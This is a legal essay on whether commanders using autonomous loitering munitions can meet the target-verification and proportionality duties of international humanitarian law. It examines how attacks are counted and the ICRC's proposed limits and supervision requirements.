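The class reading comes mainly from the debate about autonomous weapons. In November 2022, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) brought together 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) report in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that the experts could not agree on what "specific" means in the phrase "specific military objective". The phrase is traditionally interpreted as one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target. Some participants thought that it could also cover a "class of objectives" or a "specific target group". On that view, a weapon programmed to attack tanks is directed at a specific military objective when it attacks a tank. All the participants agreed that a "goal" or "mission" would be too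 broad. The legal commentaries do not clarify the meaning of "specific", which SIPRI's 2021 report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* had already described as an old and unresolved issue.

The United States took a related position in a 2019 paper quoted by Bruun and colleagues. It argued that a commander may use a weapon to engage "specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of" when the weapon was activated. This position is subtler than the class reading because each target is still specific, but the commander does not have to know about it beforehand.

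The case for the class reading is stronger than its novelty suggests. Article 51(4) prohibits attacks that by their nature strike military objectives and civilians "without distinction". It also requires attacks to be directed at a "specific" military objective, which can be read as ruling out fire at nothing in particular. One author cited by Bruun and colleagues gives the example of a blindly fired artillery shell. A munition that attacks only air-defence vehicles, and not buses, tractors or ambulances, distinguishes between military and civilian objects, arguably better than many weapons that a person aims. If "specific" meant "individually known to the attacker", a gun crew firing sensor-fused shells at a tank company in a wood would be making an indiscriminate attack even with no civilians anywhere near, and it is difficult to see what purpose that rule would serve.

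Several experts at the workshop objected that Article 51(5)(a), which prohibits a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives as a single one, might rule out programming one weapon to attack several distinct targets on the same mission. But the prohibition applies only to cities, towns, villages and other places with a similar concentration of civilians. It also seems to have been meant for a different practice. According to the commentary in *Draft additional protocols*, the drafters wanted to ban carpet bombing, in which air forces devastated whole districts to hit a few military objectives "suspected to lie somewhere or other within an area". The commander in version C similarly suspects that targets are somewhere in an area, but the munitions don't bomb the space between them. The objection is stronger if the commander makes one overall judgement about harm to civilians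 for a whole district and never considers the surroundings of each vehicle.

So a class may well be "specific" enough for Article 51(4)(a), at least when its members are all military by nature and the weapon recognises them reliably. This does not settle the duty to verify, because Article 51 concerns where the attacker directs the attack, while Article 57 concerns what the attacker has to find out. A commander can direct ten munitions at "the enemy's air-defence vehicles" and still have a duty to find out whether each object the munitions strike is one. If the class reading applied to Article 57 as well, the commander would only have to verify that air-defence vehicles are military objectives. Commanders already know this, so the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify it would require nothing of them.

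A more careful defence of profile approval is that the commander verifies a bounded set, namely everything that will match the profile in this area during these two hours. Checking that set requires test results, surveillance of the roads and a forecast of civilian traffic. This is much more plausible than verifying an abstract class, and it resembles the ICRC's demand that users judge all possible strikes at activation. But it is still a forecast about objects, some of which may not be in the area yet. If a refrigerated lorry with an odd antenna arrives after ninety minutes and the munition misidentifies it as a radar vehicle, the commander will not have checked that lorry.

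### Four tasks within one duty

Sari makes the problem easier to handle by dividing verification into four tasks.

1. The attacker gathers information about the possible target and its situation.
2. The attacker assesses how reliable that information is. The first precaution listed in the US manual is a review of accuracy and reliability, and an expert manual on air and missile warfare adds that attackers should allow for enemy disinformation.
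3. The attacker characterises the target legally, by deciding whether it is a military objective and whether any other rule protects it. This is the only task that Article 57 mentions expressly.
4. The attacker individuates the target, which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the earlier work was about.

Sari derives the fourth task from the phrase "the objectives to be attacked" and from the old drafts, which required objectives to be military and also "duly identified". This task can fail even when the first three go well. An analyst can correctly identify a vehicle as a missile launcher, and the bomb can still hit the coach parked next to it because somebody copied the wrong coordinates.

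In version A, people carry out all four tasks for one vehicle. A reconnaissance drone films it beside the barn. An analyst considers whether the picture is recent and clear, and whether the vehicle could be a decoy. Someone concludes that it is a working enemy air-defence vehicle and therefore a military objective. Before releasing the munition, the crew confirms that the vehicle on the screen is still the one in the file. If the munition then steers itself by camera, the steering helps keep it aimed at the specific vehicle that a person has already decided to attack.

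The order is different in version C. The legal characterisation comes first and applies to a type of object: enemy air-defence vehicles are military objectives by nature. People also do part of the first two tasks in advance, by collecting intelligence on the area, testing how well the software recognises the vehicles and setting the level of confidence at which it may strike. The rest happens in flight, when the munition's camera gathers information about an actual vehicle and the software checks whether the match reaches that level. Individuation also has to happen in flight and last until the strike, so a munition that detects a vehicle, circles into position and then dives must still be following the same vehicle. If two vehicles pass behind a building and one comes out, the software has to determine which one it is.

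The legal characterisation in version C is also less complete than it looks, because Article 57 requires attackers to check for special protection as well as military status. Armies often build armoured ambulances on the same hulls as their fighting vehicles. An ambulance on the hull of an air-defence vehicle belongs to the enemy's army but is protected from attack. Classifying air-defence vehicles as lawful targets is correct for the type, but it does not protect an ambulance that the camera cannot tell apart from them. How much of the third task people have finished before launch therefore depends on the profile. A Harpy's user has finished most of it, since an ambulance does not emit the signal of an air-defence radar, but the user of a munition that identifies targets by hull shape has finished much less.

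Ordinary targeting procedure shows why the last task cannot simply be dropped. In NATO's planned operations, headquarters staff examine a folder of intelligence and approve the target it describes, sometimes days or weeks before the strike. Shortly before the attack, the attacking forces must identify the actual person or object as the approved target. In Sari's view, only this step completes the duty, because the earlier steps assess a description. A commander who approves a target profile also works from a description, and a far more general one.

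### How hard must the attacker try, and how sure must they be?

Because states replaced "shall ensure" with "everything feasible", verification is a duty of conduct. An attacker who makes every practicable check and still hits a civilian lorry has not necessarily broken Article 57, but one who makes no checks has broken it even if the target turns out to be a missile launcher. This supports profile approval in one respect, because occasional mistakes, which people also make, are not enough on their own to rule out a weapon.

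The standard is also inconvenient because what is feasible depends on the means available. New Zealand's manual directs commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their existing information is, and how much risk their forces would run to gather more. If the munitions in version C send back clear video and an analyst is free to watch it, looking at each vehicle before the strike takes a few seconds. A commander who skips that look needs a military reason, such as jamming or a target that will disappear in the meantime. The same deployment may therefore satisfy the duty when the enemy is jamming every frequency but violate it when the video link works.

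The treaty doesn't specify how certain the attacker must be after making the effort. According to Sari, governments and other authorities have given quite different answers:

- The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls for more information even if there is "only slight doubt". Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic, since some doubt almost always remains in war.
- France and Spain require "reasonable certainty".
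- Norway permits an attack only if the person or object is more likely than not to be a lawful target.
- The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial".
- The United States requires an honest belief in good faith and excludes "mere speculation". That someone is a man of military age, for instance, is not enough.

Sari thinks that the required certainty depends on the military advantage and on how much harm a misidentification would cause, and that looking for one fixed threshold is a mistake. Two expert manuals, one on air and missile warfare and one on cyber operations, also do not set a figure.

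This vagueness is a bigger problem for a programmer than for a human attacker, because the programmer has to enter a number. That number alone also doesn't determine what share of matches will be correct, which depends on the mix of vehicles in the area. Suppose that the software in version C recognises 95 per cent of the air-defence vehicles it sees and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries for them. In an area with 4 air-defence vehicles and 36 lorries, it would on average match 3.8 air-defence vehicles and 0.36 lorries, so about 91 per cent of its matches would be correct. With 400 lorries, it would on average match 4 of them, and only about 49 per cent of its matches would be correct. The first result easily satisfies Norway's standard and perhaps satisfies the French one. The second fails Norway's standard and would be difficult to defend under any of the others.

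The weapon is the same in both cases, but the certainty that a match provides depends on the traffic, which can change within the two hours. A commander who approves a profile therefore cannot rely on the manufacturer's test results alone, however good they are.

If Sari is right that the required certainty varies with the stakes, profile approval raises another difficulty. A person would want to be surer about a vehicle outside a school than about the same vehicle in a quarry. A confidence level set before launch applies to both, unless the software can recognise a school and adjust. The commander would have to set it high enough for the worst place in the area, and the munitions would then fail to attack many real targets in the quarry. This is a drawback of profile approval, but not a legal objection to it. A commander can avoid the problem by accepting the missed targets or by drawing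 the area so that it contains no school.

### Why one check is not enough

Any check becomes less reliable as time passes. *Draft additional protocols* gave two reasons for placing separate obligations on those who launch an attack: earlier observations may have been partly wrong, and the situation may have changed completely since the planning. The final treaty kept this idea in the duty to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

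Several states' manuals require verification to continue after a target is first identified or approved. The United Kingdom requires staff to review target lists constantly, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. Denmark and Norway state that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty. Norway also requires forces that have lost sight of a person to identify that person again before attacking. France calls for positive identification during the analysis and again before any engagement. Sari concludes that verification continues from the first planning until the engagement begins.

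An approval of "any vehicle of this type within 100 square kilometres" can go out of date, just as an entry for one particular building on an approved target list can. An air-defence vehicle will still be military equipment in two hours, but the commander may no longer know who is driving through the area, whether the enemy has withdrawn and left damaged vehicles behind, or whether a ceasefire has begun. In version A the crew can look again just before release, but in version C somebody would have to keep watching the area and be able to recall the munitions, or the munitions would have to detect the change themselves.

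### What remains open

The evidence fairly strongly supports a duty to verify each object, not only its class. The definition in Article 52(2) depends on circumstances, the drafters had reconnaissance in mind, and the manuals describe checking the person or object about to be hit. The opposing arguments are good, but they concern the word "specific" in a different article. Each vehicle must therefore be checked as thoroughly as feasible before a munition strikes it. Approving the class is part of verification but does not replace this check.

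The text is much less clear about who must carry out the check. Article 57 places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria thought this could realistically mean only senior commanders. The British manual extends the duty down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative, if the soldier has some discretion over the attack. Both readings give the duty to people, but people have long used instruments to verify targets, and the drafters themselves mentioned radar and infra-red sensors.

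SIPRI found three views among states and experts about how far machines may help with legal evaluations. Some hold that humans must make these evaluations themselves. Others care mainly about reducing unlawful harm and accept that a machine may in principle carry out some of the evaluation. A third group holds that only humans are responsible, but that they may rely on machines and perhaps ought to when this reduces harm. The words "those who plan or decide" fit the first and third views better than the second, but they don't settle which of those two is right. The disagreement extends to whether a munition may itself pick out the particular object it attacks.

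The article also does not specify exactly when verification must happen. "To be attacked" means that it must come before the attack, which is easy to apply when a pilot drops one bomb on one bridge. In version C, the attack might begin when the commander activates the munitions or when one of them starts its dive. If it begins at activation, "the objectives to be attacked" are up to ten vehicles that nobody has found yet. If each dive is a new attack, there is a particular vehicle to verify each time, but the commander may be doing something else by then.

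## Is each strike a separate attack, or is the whole deployment one attack?

Suppose that in version C the commander activates the ten munitions at 14:00, and by 16:00 they have destroyed six vehicles. The commander may have launched one attack or six. The number matters because most of the rules that protect civilians apply to each attack separately. If the deployment is one attack, the commander might satisfy them with one overall judgement that the targets are military and that the civilian harm expected across the area is not excessive compared with what the whole deployment should achieve. If each strike is an attack, each needs its own assessment, and the low risk to civilians from five strikes in open fields cannot offset the harm expected from a sixth beside a crowded bus stop.

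It also matters when an attack begins. If all six attacks began at 14:00, the commander decided upon them when activating the munitions. If each began only when a munition picked out a vehicle, the commander had only planned them, and somebody or something else decided upon them later.

### What the definition leaves open

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, but it doesn't specify when an attack starts, when it ends or how much violence a single attack can include. A rifle shot is an act of violence, and arguably so is a bombardment that lasts all afternoon.

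SIPRI's 2021 report points out that lawyers faced this problem before autonomous weapons, with mines, drones and cyber operations. Military usage doesn't help much, because many national manuals define "attack" differently from the treaty. The United States argued in 2019 that the legal rules apply to attacks, not to the firing or activation of a weapon as such. In its view, a single firing may be only part of an attack, and activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. The second point is sensible for a gun that a crew switches on in an empty sea, but harder to accept for munitions that a commander has sent out to find and destroy something.

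### When an attack might begin

SIPRI explores two ways to identify when an attack starts. One is to ask when a person or object becomes directly endangered, an idea it takes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol. The other is to look for the human act that sets the attack off. Under the endangerment test, the attack in version C could start at any of three moments.

The earliest is activation, at 14:00, when the munitions begin comparing what they detect with the target profile. From then on everyone in the area is arguably in danger, including a lorry driver who crosses it unharmed. The commander must have finished the legal assessments by then, and the duty to cancel or suspend the attack if something goes wrong clearly applies for the full two hours.

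A later possibility is the moment when the software identifies a potential target, say at 15:10. By then there is a particular vehicle to verify, in a particular street, and a definite group of bystanders to consider. But a person can do this only if they are watching at 15:10 and can stop the munition. Otherwise, either the software makes the check or no check is made.

The last possibility is that the attack begins when the software selects the vehicle for a strike, perhaps a minute later. This leaves almost no time for anyone to intervene. Oddly, it would also mean that no attack took place if munitions searched a town for two hours and found nothing.

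Even if the attack started late, the commander would still have to think ahead, because Article 57 also addresses those who "plan" an attack. SIPRI stresses that the law covers conduct before and after an attack as well as during it. The dispute is about whether thinking ahead is enough. SIPRI also mentions an even earlier possible starting point, when someone programs the targeting parameters, but a profile in a database does not yet endanger anybody.

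The end of an attack is less controversial, though not always easy to recognise. Under the endangerment test, an attack ends when the weapon is switched off or destroyed, runs out of ammunition or stops searching. If the commander changes the target profile partway through, what follows could be a new attack or the continuation of a suspended one. The difference matters because a new attack presumably requires new legal assessments, while a resumed one may not.

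### The ICRC's combined answer

According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object, whether it strikes once or several times at once. Each attack begins when the weapon is activated. On this view, the commander in version C launched six attacks, which all began at 14:00 and ended at different times. The ICRC acknowledges that others take different views.

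The part of this answer about counting attacks is convincing. The munitions struck six objects in six places, each with its own bystanders, so it's natural to call this six acts of violence. The main alternative, counting activations, makes the number depend on the control panel. The same ten munitions would make one attack if launched with one button and ten attacks if launched with ten, although nothing would differ for the people on the ground. A Phalanx left on for a week would carry out only one attack, however many missiles it fired at near the ship.

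The other half has stranger consequences. If a crew switches on a Phalanx in the morning and it shoots down a missile in the evening, the attack on the missile began hours before the enemy fired it. If no missile comes, there was no attack. Lawyers can accept a legal fiction like this if there is a good reason for it, and the ICRC offers two: the law on mines, and the principle that humans must make the legal assessments.

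### Does the law on mines support it?

The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts mines and booby traps. Article 3(8) repeats part of Additional Protocol I's ban on indiscriminate attacks, but it uses the term "indiscriminate use", which it defines as any "placement" of mines with certain effects. The legal test therefore applies to what people do when they lay a mine, even though it may explode months later. SIPRI considers activation probably the closest equivalent to placement for an autonomous weapon.

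This precedent shows that states have been willing to apply rules that usually govern attacks to the last human act, when the victim is still unknown. But it doesn't show that they regarded that act as the start of an attack. The drafters replaced the word "attacks" with "use", which may mean that they thought the two were equivalent, as SIPRI suggests. It may equally mean that they doubted whether laying a mine was an attack and wanted a rule that applied either way.

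The comparison is also weaker for weapons that travel. A mine endangers people where it is laid, but a Harpy may fly a long way before it reaches its search area, and it threatens no radar on the way. SIPRI therefore sees a possible exception for weapons that people activate outside the area of operation and that start searching only on arrival. The ICRC's definition has no such exception, because it ties activation to the point after which the weapon needs no further human action.

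The precedent doesn't support the ICRC's way of counting attacks either. Article 3(8) covers the placement of mines but doesn't establish whether a field of two hundred mines involves one attack or two hundred. The Protocol repeats Additional Protocol I's ban on treating clearly separated military objectives in a town or village as one, which is an argument against merging strikes there, but it doesn't provide a general method of counting.

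The history of mines weakens the case for judging everything when the weapon is placed. Amended Protocol II added requirements for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active, but the ICRC notes that most states found this approach inadequate for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997.

### Does the human-only premise assume the answer?

The ICRC's second argument starts from the premise that humans must make the assessments that IHL requires. Because an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation, humans can make those assessments only before activation. This fits the view that the attack begins at activation.

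The conclusion is weaker than it may seem, even if one accepts every step. People often finish assessing an attack before it begins. If a headquarters approves an air strike on Monday and the strike takes place on Thursday, nobody would say that the attack began on Monday. In the same way, a human assessment may be needed by 14:00 even if the attack begins at 15:10. The ICRC claims only that its reading is "consistent" with the human requirement, which is true, but a later starting point could be consistent with it too.

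The claim that humans can make the assessments only before activation is also too strong. Autonomous weapons don't need human intervention after activation, but many allow it. The ICRC itself wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information during the attack where feasible. A supervisor who sees a school bus next to the target and calls off the munition has made a legal assessment after activation.

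The first step is the most contested, because whether software may carry out part of the required assessment is one of the main points in dispute between the ICRC and Sari. If the ICRC uses the premise that only humans may carry out the assessment to fix when the attack starts, it can't then use that starting point to prove that no check may happen in flight, because the argument would be circular. The ICRC does defend the premise separately, by pointing to the treaty's references to "those who plan or decide" and to repeated statements by governments that human judgement is essential. But the definition of an attack adds no support to those arguments, so they have to succeed without it.

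Sari notes that an attacker has to verify a target before judging proportionality, since the proportionality rule concerns attacks on military objectives. If nobody can fully verify a vehicle at 14:00 because no munition has found it yet, the commander cannot complete the proportionality assessment for it then either, even if the attack is treated as starting at 14:00.

The ICRC places the start of an attack at activation, which lets it require human judgement and still accept a Phalanx in the open sea. If humans had to make every assessment and each attack began only when the weapon selected a target, it would be easy to conclude that nobody could lawfully use an autonomous weapon unless a person was there to judge each target. The practical part of the ICRC's position does not depend on when the attack starts, however. According to SIPRI, both sides in the dispute over machine assessments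 expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects.

### Grouping strikes: the "attack as a whole"

When assessing proportionality, many states do want to consider several strikes together. Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom have declared that the military advantage to be weighed is the advantage from the attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The United States takes a similar position in its military manual. The reason is that one strike may achieve little unless others succeed too. If a river has two bridges, destroying one doesn't stop an army, but destroying both may.

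The ICRC applies this idea to loitering weapons sent against the radars of an air-defence system as part of a larger air attack on that system. Suppose the system has five radars with overlapping coverage. Destroying one opens no gap, but destroying all five lets aircraft through. One radar stands beside a farmhouse where a family lives. If the commander considers that radar alone, the advantage is close to nothing and the likely deaths are excessive. If he or she considers it as one of five strikes that together disable the system, the advantage is much greater and the strike may be lawful.

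Even here, the ICRC keeps a separate proportionality assessment for each strike, in which the commander assesses that strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. A commander could mistakenly credit each of the five strikes with the full value of disabling the system, which would count the same advantage five times but the harm to the family at the farmhouse only once.

The calculation also depends on the other strikes succeeding. If three munitions crash on the way, the gap in the radar coverage will not open, and most of the justification for the strike near the farmhouse disappears. The legal test is what the commander could reasonably anticipate, so bad luck alone does not make the launch unlawful. But if nobody can recall the weapon after launch, the commander should consider partial failure beforehand.

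Now suppose the commander sends the ten munitions to look for any enemy military vehicle in the same 100 square kilometres. They hit a tank near a village, an army fuel lorry on a main road and a radio vehicle in a wood. The vehicles belong to different units and have no common task. The three strikes share a launch time and a target profile, but destroying one vehicle does not make destroying the others more valuable. The ICRC therefore requires the commander to consider the advantage of each strike independently. The commander has to ask whether destroying one fuel lorry, wherever it turns up, would justify the harm to whoever is next to it.

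Version C as originally described could be one attack or several. The commander can assess the advantage of the strikes together if the air-defence vehicles all protect the same stretch of front, but not if they are stragglers from several units, even though the munitions, the profile and the area are the same. Whether the targets are related depends on the plan and the enemy's organisation, and a commander could probably describe any set of tanks as parts of one "armoured force". The ICRC's requirement that an attack as a whole be a finite event with defined limits is a sound safeguard but not very precise, and Article 36 (2015) had already warned that autonomy could stretch the notion of an attack.

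The declarations also give only limited support to profile approval, because they concern the military advantage in the proportionality assessment. They do not allow a commander to verify five radars as one object. If a munition misidentifies a mobile crane as the fifth radar, the crane does not become a lawful target just because the other four targets were real radars.

### Counting shots, targets or activations

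The narrowest reading treats every firing as a separate attack. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, concludes that this reading would rule out autonomous weapons entirely. It has this effect when combined, as it often is, with the assumption that a human commander must make legal determinations for each individual attack. A person would then have to make a new determination before every shot, and a weapon that waits for this is no longer autonomous. The reading would not rule out autonomous weapons under the ICRC's approach, which allows a commander to assess many attacks at activation.

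A reading of the law isn't wrong just because it would outlaw a type of weapon, since the law does outlaw some weapons. A better objection to counting each strike as a separate attack is that this fits ordinary fighting badly. A soldier who fires a burst of ten rounds at one machine-gun post would have carried out ten attacks, each with its own proportionality assessment. Kwik argues that this reading is inconsistent with targeting principles and practice, but also rejects the opposite extreme of treating each activation as one attack, because a single decision could then permit extensive autonomous activity.

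An example in the Asser Institute's (2024) summary of the paper shows how much the number of attacks depends on what is counted. At noon, a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock, the commander deploys it again, against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Counting shots gives thirteen attacks, counting targets eight, and counting activations two. Kwik counts five, presumably because the platoon's tanks were close together and so count as one attack, while the tanks on the city's roads were farther apart and count as four.

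Kwik's test is how close the strikes are in time and space, which commanders have to judge in context. The result determines how often the duty to verify or cancel arises, and which engagements the commander may group together when assessing proportionality. The test matches common sense better than counting shots or activations. Striking four tanks in one field endangers the same bystanders, so one look at the field may be enough, but if the tanks are at four road junctions, the bystanders differ and the commander needs to consider each junction.

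The test is easier to apply after the strikes than before them. At 14:00 the commander in version C has to decide without knowing whether the munitions will hit six vehicles in one column within two minutes, or six vehicles in six villages over two hours. Kwik's approach might count the first outcome as one attack and the second as six. The safe course is to assume that every strike will be a separate attack, unless the area and the time window are so small that all the strikes are bound to fall close together.

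## Can a commander judge every possible strike before activating the weapon?

If every strike counts as a separate attack, the commander in version C must assess up to ten attacks at 14:00, before the munitions have found a single vehicle. The ICRC thinks a commander can sometimes do this. On its view, the commander must be satisfied that every strike will be lawful, wherever in the area and whenever in the two hours it happens, but doesn't need to know which vehicles the munitions will hit.

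### How the ICRC reached this position

The ICRC took its first list of limits from weapons that armed forces already had. In April 2016, it observed that control over missile-defence guns and similar weapons seemed to require certain constraints (ICRC 2016). These weapons were used only to stop incoming projectiles, they struck mainly objects and vehicles, and their users restricted the area and time in which they operated.

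The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), written for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, explains why limits on a weapon's use help. It distinguishes reliability, which is about how often a system fails, from predictability, which is about how the system will perform in particular circumstances. A munition's engine, camera and warhead may work every time, but its user may still be unable to predict what it will hit, because that depends on who drives past. Limiting the task, the surroundings, the time and the area makes the outcome more predictable without changing the machine. With machine learning, the user often can't tell how the software gets from an image to a match, and such limits don't solve that problem.

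Until 2021 the ICRC left open whether states should make these limits binding. In May of that year the ICRC (2021) called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, area, scale and situations of use, and would require human supervision. The ICRC's main legal reason was that circumstances may change after launch and invalidate the user's decision. A vehicle may no longer be a military objective when the weapon reaches it, or a strike that was proportionate at launch may have become excessive.

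The wording of these limits has changed since then, mostly towards stricter rules. In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits on types of target "such as constraining them to" military objectives by nature. Its 2025 and 2026 texts would permit no other targets. The ICRC also first gave places without civilians as an example of a limit on situations. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, it asked for weaker limits that "avoid concentrations of civilians or civilian objects", which might allow a weapon near an isolated farm. The later texts make the absence of civilians a requirement.

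The ICRC has become more flexible on supervision. In 2021 it wanted rules that ensured effective human supervision. Since 2024 it has asked for such supervision "to the maximum extent feasible", and for a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon if nobody can intervene.

The ICRC's October 2025 position paper sets out the duty to judge every possible strike. The later edition, dated December 2025 and posted in March 2026, repeats that passage word for word. The other edits are small, but some matter. In October the ICRC warned that the chance to regulate these weapons before anyone used them in conflicts was closing. In the later edition, it warns instead that emerging patterns of use "may become difficult to reverse". The new summary describes existing autonomous weapons as "often" under human supervision, which fits the Harpy and sensor-fused shells better than the "almost all"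 still in the main text.

### What the commander has to establish

The ICRC thinks that people must make the legal judgements before activation, when they don't yet know what the weapon will strike. On this view, they have to judge all the strikes that could follow, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", and account for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" between activation and strike. The ICRC adds that this is possible only under strict constraints, because without them there are too many outcomes to consider.

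A person can judge a set of strikes without picturing each one. In a November 2026 interview in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, describes the risks as relatively limited when a warship on the high seas defends itself against missiles with identifiable signatures. The crew doesn't know when or from which direction a missile will come, but neither affects whether shooting it down is lawful, so the possible strikes are alike in every respect that matters to the law.

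In version C, a strike on an air-defence vehicle may be lawful in a wood but unlawful next to a clinic. The commander could deal with this by looking for the worst case, meaning the place and time within the 100 square kilometres at which a strike would do the most harm for the least military gain. If that is a village square at half past three, and a strike there would be excessive, the commander has to take the village out of the area or end the time window earlier. Once even the worst remaining strike would be lawful, the commander has judged all of them. This takes a map, some knowledge of local life and a weapon that reliably stays inside its boundaries.

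It is less clear how sure the commander must be. The ICRC writes that users must "ensure" that all possible strikes comply. Taken literally, this is a standard no one could meet, because any weapon can malfunction. States also rejected the words "shall ensure" when they negotiated the duty of verification in the 1970s, and settled on "everything feasible". But elsewhere the position paper says only that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. The most sensible reading is that the ICRC wants reasonable certainty, not a guarantee.

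The required certainty could still apply to each strike or to all of them together. Suppose the commander is 95 per cent sure that each of ten strikes is lawful, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all ten are lawful is about 60 per cent. The phrase "any and all possible strikes" suggests that the commander should consider this lower figure. But a pilot who flies ten separate bombing missions, each with 95 per cent certainty, has the same 60 per cent chance that all are lawful, and nobody concludes from this that the tenth was unlawful. Because the ICRC counts each strike as a separate attack, it seems fairer to ask how certain the commander was about each one. The combined chance still matters for deciding whether the deployment is wise.

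The commander also has to understand the weapon well enough to make the forecast. The ICRC says this includes understanding the sensors, the target profile, and how darkness, weather, tampering or enemy deception might affect them. It gives the comparison of a satellite-guided bomb, whose user has to know what happens if the enemy falsifies the satellite signal. A commander doesn't need to be able to write the software. But a commander who knows that the munition did well in tests, and doesn't know that the tests took place in clear summer weather, doesn't know enough to use it in November fog.

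In the ICRC's view, some weapons fail this requirement wherever they are used. Its main example is a weapon whose software keeps learning after activation, so that it may strike in circumstances the user never foresaw. The ICRC also doubts that complex swarms can meet the requirement, because people can describe their behaviour only in terms of probabilities. That reason is too broad as it stands, since artillery crews also work with probabilities. They know roughly how widely their shells will scatter but not where each will land. However, many test firings have established that spread, and it changes little from one field to the next. If a swarm behaves differently over a market town than over a test range, its test results don't give a commander a similarly reliable basis for prediction.

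### What can change after activation

The object itself may stop being a lawful target. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. If the soldiers get off at 14:40 and the weapon strikes at 15:00, it hits an ordinary bus, though the bus looks the same as it did at 14:00. A target profile also works poorly for finding objects that are military objectives because of the enemy's plans for them, since sensors cannot detect those plans.

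The surroundings may change even if the target does not. An air-defence vehicle that was in a wood at activation may drive into a village, or civilians may walk up to it. The ICRC points out that the military advantage of destroying identical objects can also change with the wider course of the fighting. If the aircraft that needed a gap in the air defences have already turned back, destroying the vehicle is worth much less than it was an hour before.

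The commander has to allow only for changes that are reasonably foreseeable, but in version C many changes are. A commander can find out when the sun sets, when the school closes and on which day the market opens. The commander can't predict that a particular family will stop to change a tyre beside a missile launcher, but can predict that some cars will stop somewhere on a busy road during two hours. Because the commander is approving a kind of strike rather than a particular one, the forecast has to cover kinds of change. A commander in version A who sends a munition at one vehicle three minutes away has much less to predict.

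According to the ICRC, the user's judgement is more likely to become outdated when the targets' legal status changes quickly, when the attack lasts longer, covers a larger area or involves more strikes, and when the surroundings are crowded or complex. The limits it proposes closely match these factors.

### Why the ICRC wants each limit

Military objectives by nature keep their status more reliably than other targets and are usually easier to recognise. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to detect the signature of a certain enemy submarine, but civilians fleeing in utility trucks could easily trigger one set to detect the utility trucks of enemy soldiers. An object's legal status is separate from how it appears to a sensor. An armoured ambulance, for example, is legally protected but can look like a fighting vehicle.

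The ICRC claims only that this limit lowers the risk, and the limit does little to protect bystanders. Gisel worries that a loitering munition might dive onto a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use. The radar is a military objective by nature, and its signal is unmistakable. The law doesn't forbid every such strike, but somebody has to weigh the harm to civilians against the value of the radar, and the signal contains no information about those civilians.

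Limits on area and duration help with that comparison. The commander can find out what is in a small area, and in a short window that knowledge doesn't have time to go out of date. A small area is also easier to supervise. The ICRC proposes no maximum number of square kilometres or minutes, which is reasonable, because 100 square kilometres of open sea may contain only water and one square kilometre of a city may contain 20,000 people. But without figures, the rule adds little to the commander's general duty to keep the area and the window small enough to judge. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* acknowledges that the recommendations are "not ready-made treaty text".

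A limit on the number of strikes protects people if the forecast is wrong. If the munitions mistake a certain model of lorry for an air-defence vehicle, launching two instead of ten reduces the maximum number of such errors from ten to two. With loitering munitions, the commander sets this limit by deciding how many to launch. A gun or an armed drone with many rounds needs a limit in its software.

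The limit on situations is the most demanding. The ICRC says these weapons should be kept away from civilians because civilian cars and buses may match the target profile, and because people may be in or near a real target. Its examples of suitable places are the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, a fenced military compound and an air exclusion zone. If an area really contains no civilians or civilian objects, a false match can't hit a civilian car, and the commander has hardly any civilian harm to weigh.

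Restricting the types of target is still useful when the commander expects no civilians in the area, because that forecast may be wrong. People come back to evacuated villages to feed animals, fetch medicine or look for relatives, often without telling either army. A restriction to military objectives by nature gives them some protection if they are there, and a short time window makes it less likely that they will have returned. If one limit fails, another may still prevent the harm.

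Supervision is meant to deal with events that the commander did not foresee. The ICRC explained in 2019 that a supervisor needs to know what is happening, have enough time to react and have a working way to intervene. The crew of a ship's gun may not have enough time, and the operator of a jammed drone has no link to it. Even when these conditions are met, people tend to trust a machine's output and may feel less responsible for harm that a machine appears to have chosen. The ICRC therefore called the ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate an absolute minimum, but not a complete solution.

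Where intervention isn't feasible, it now accepts a much weaker alternative. A munition that destroys itself after two hours can't hit anybody later, but it doesn't protect the people on the bus if the passengers change before then. Whether supervision is feasible therefore matters a great deal, and an attacker should not be able to make it infeasible just by buying weapons without a radio.

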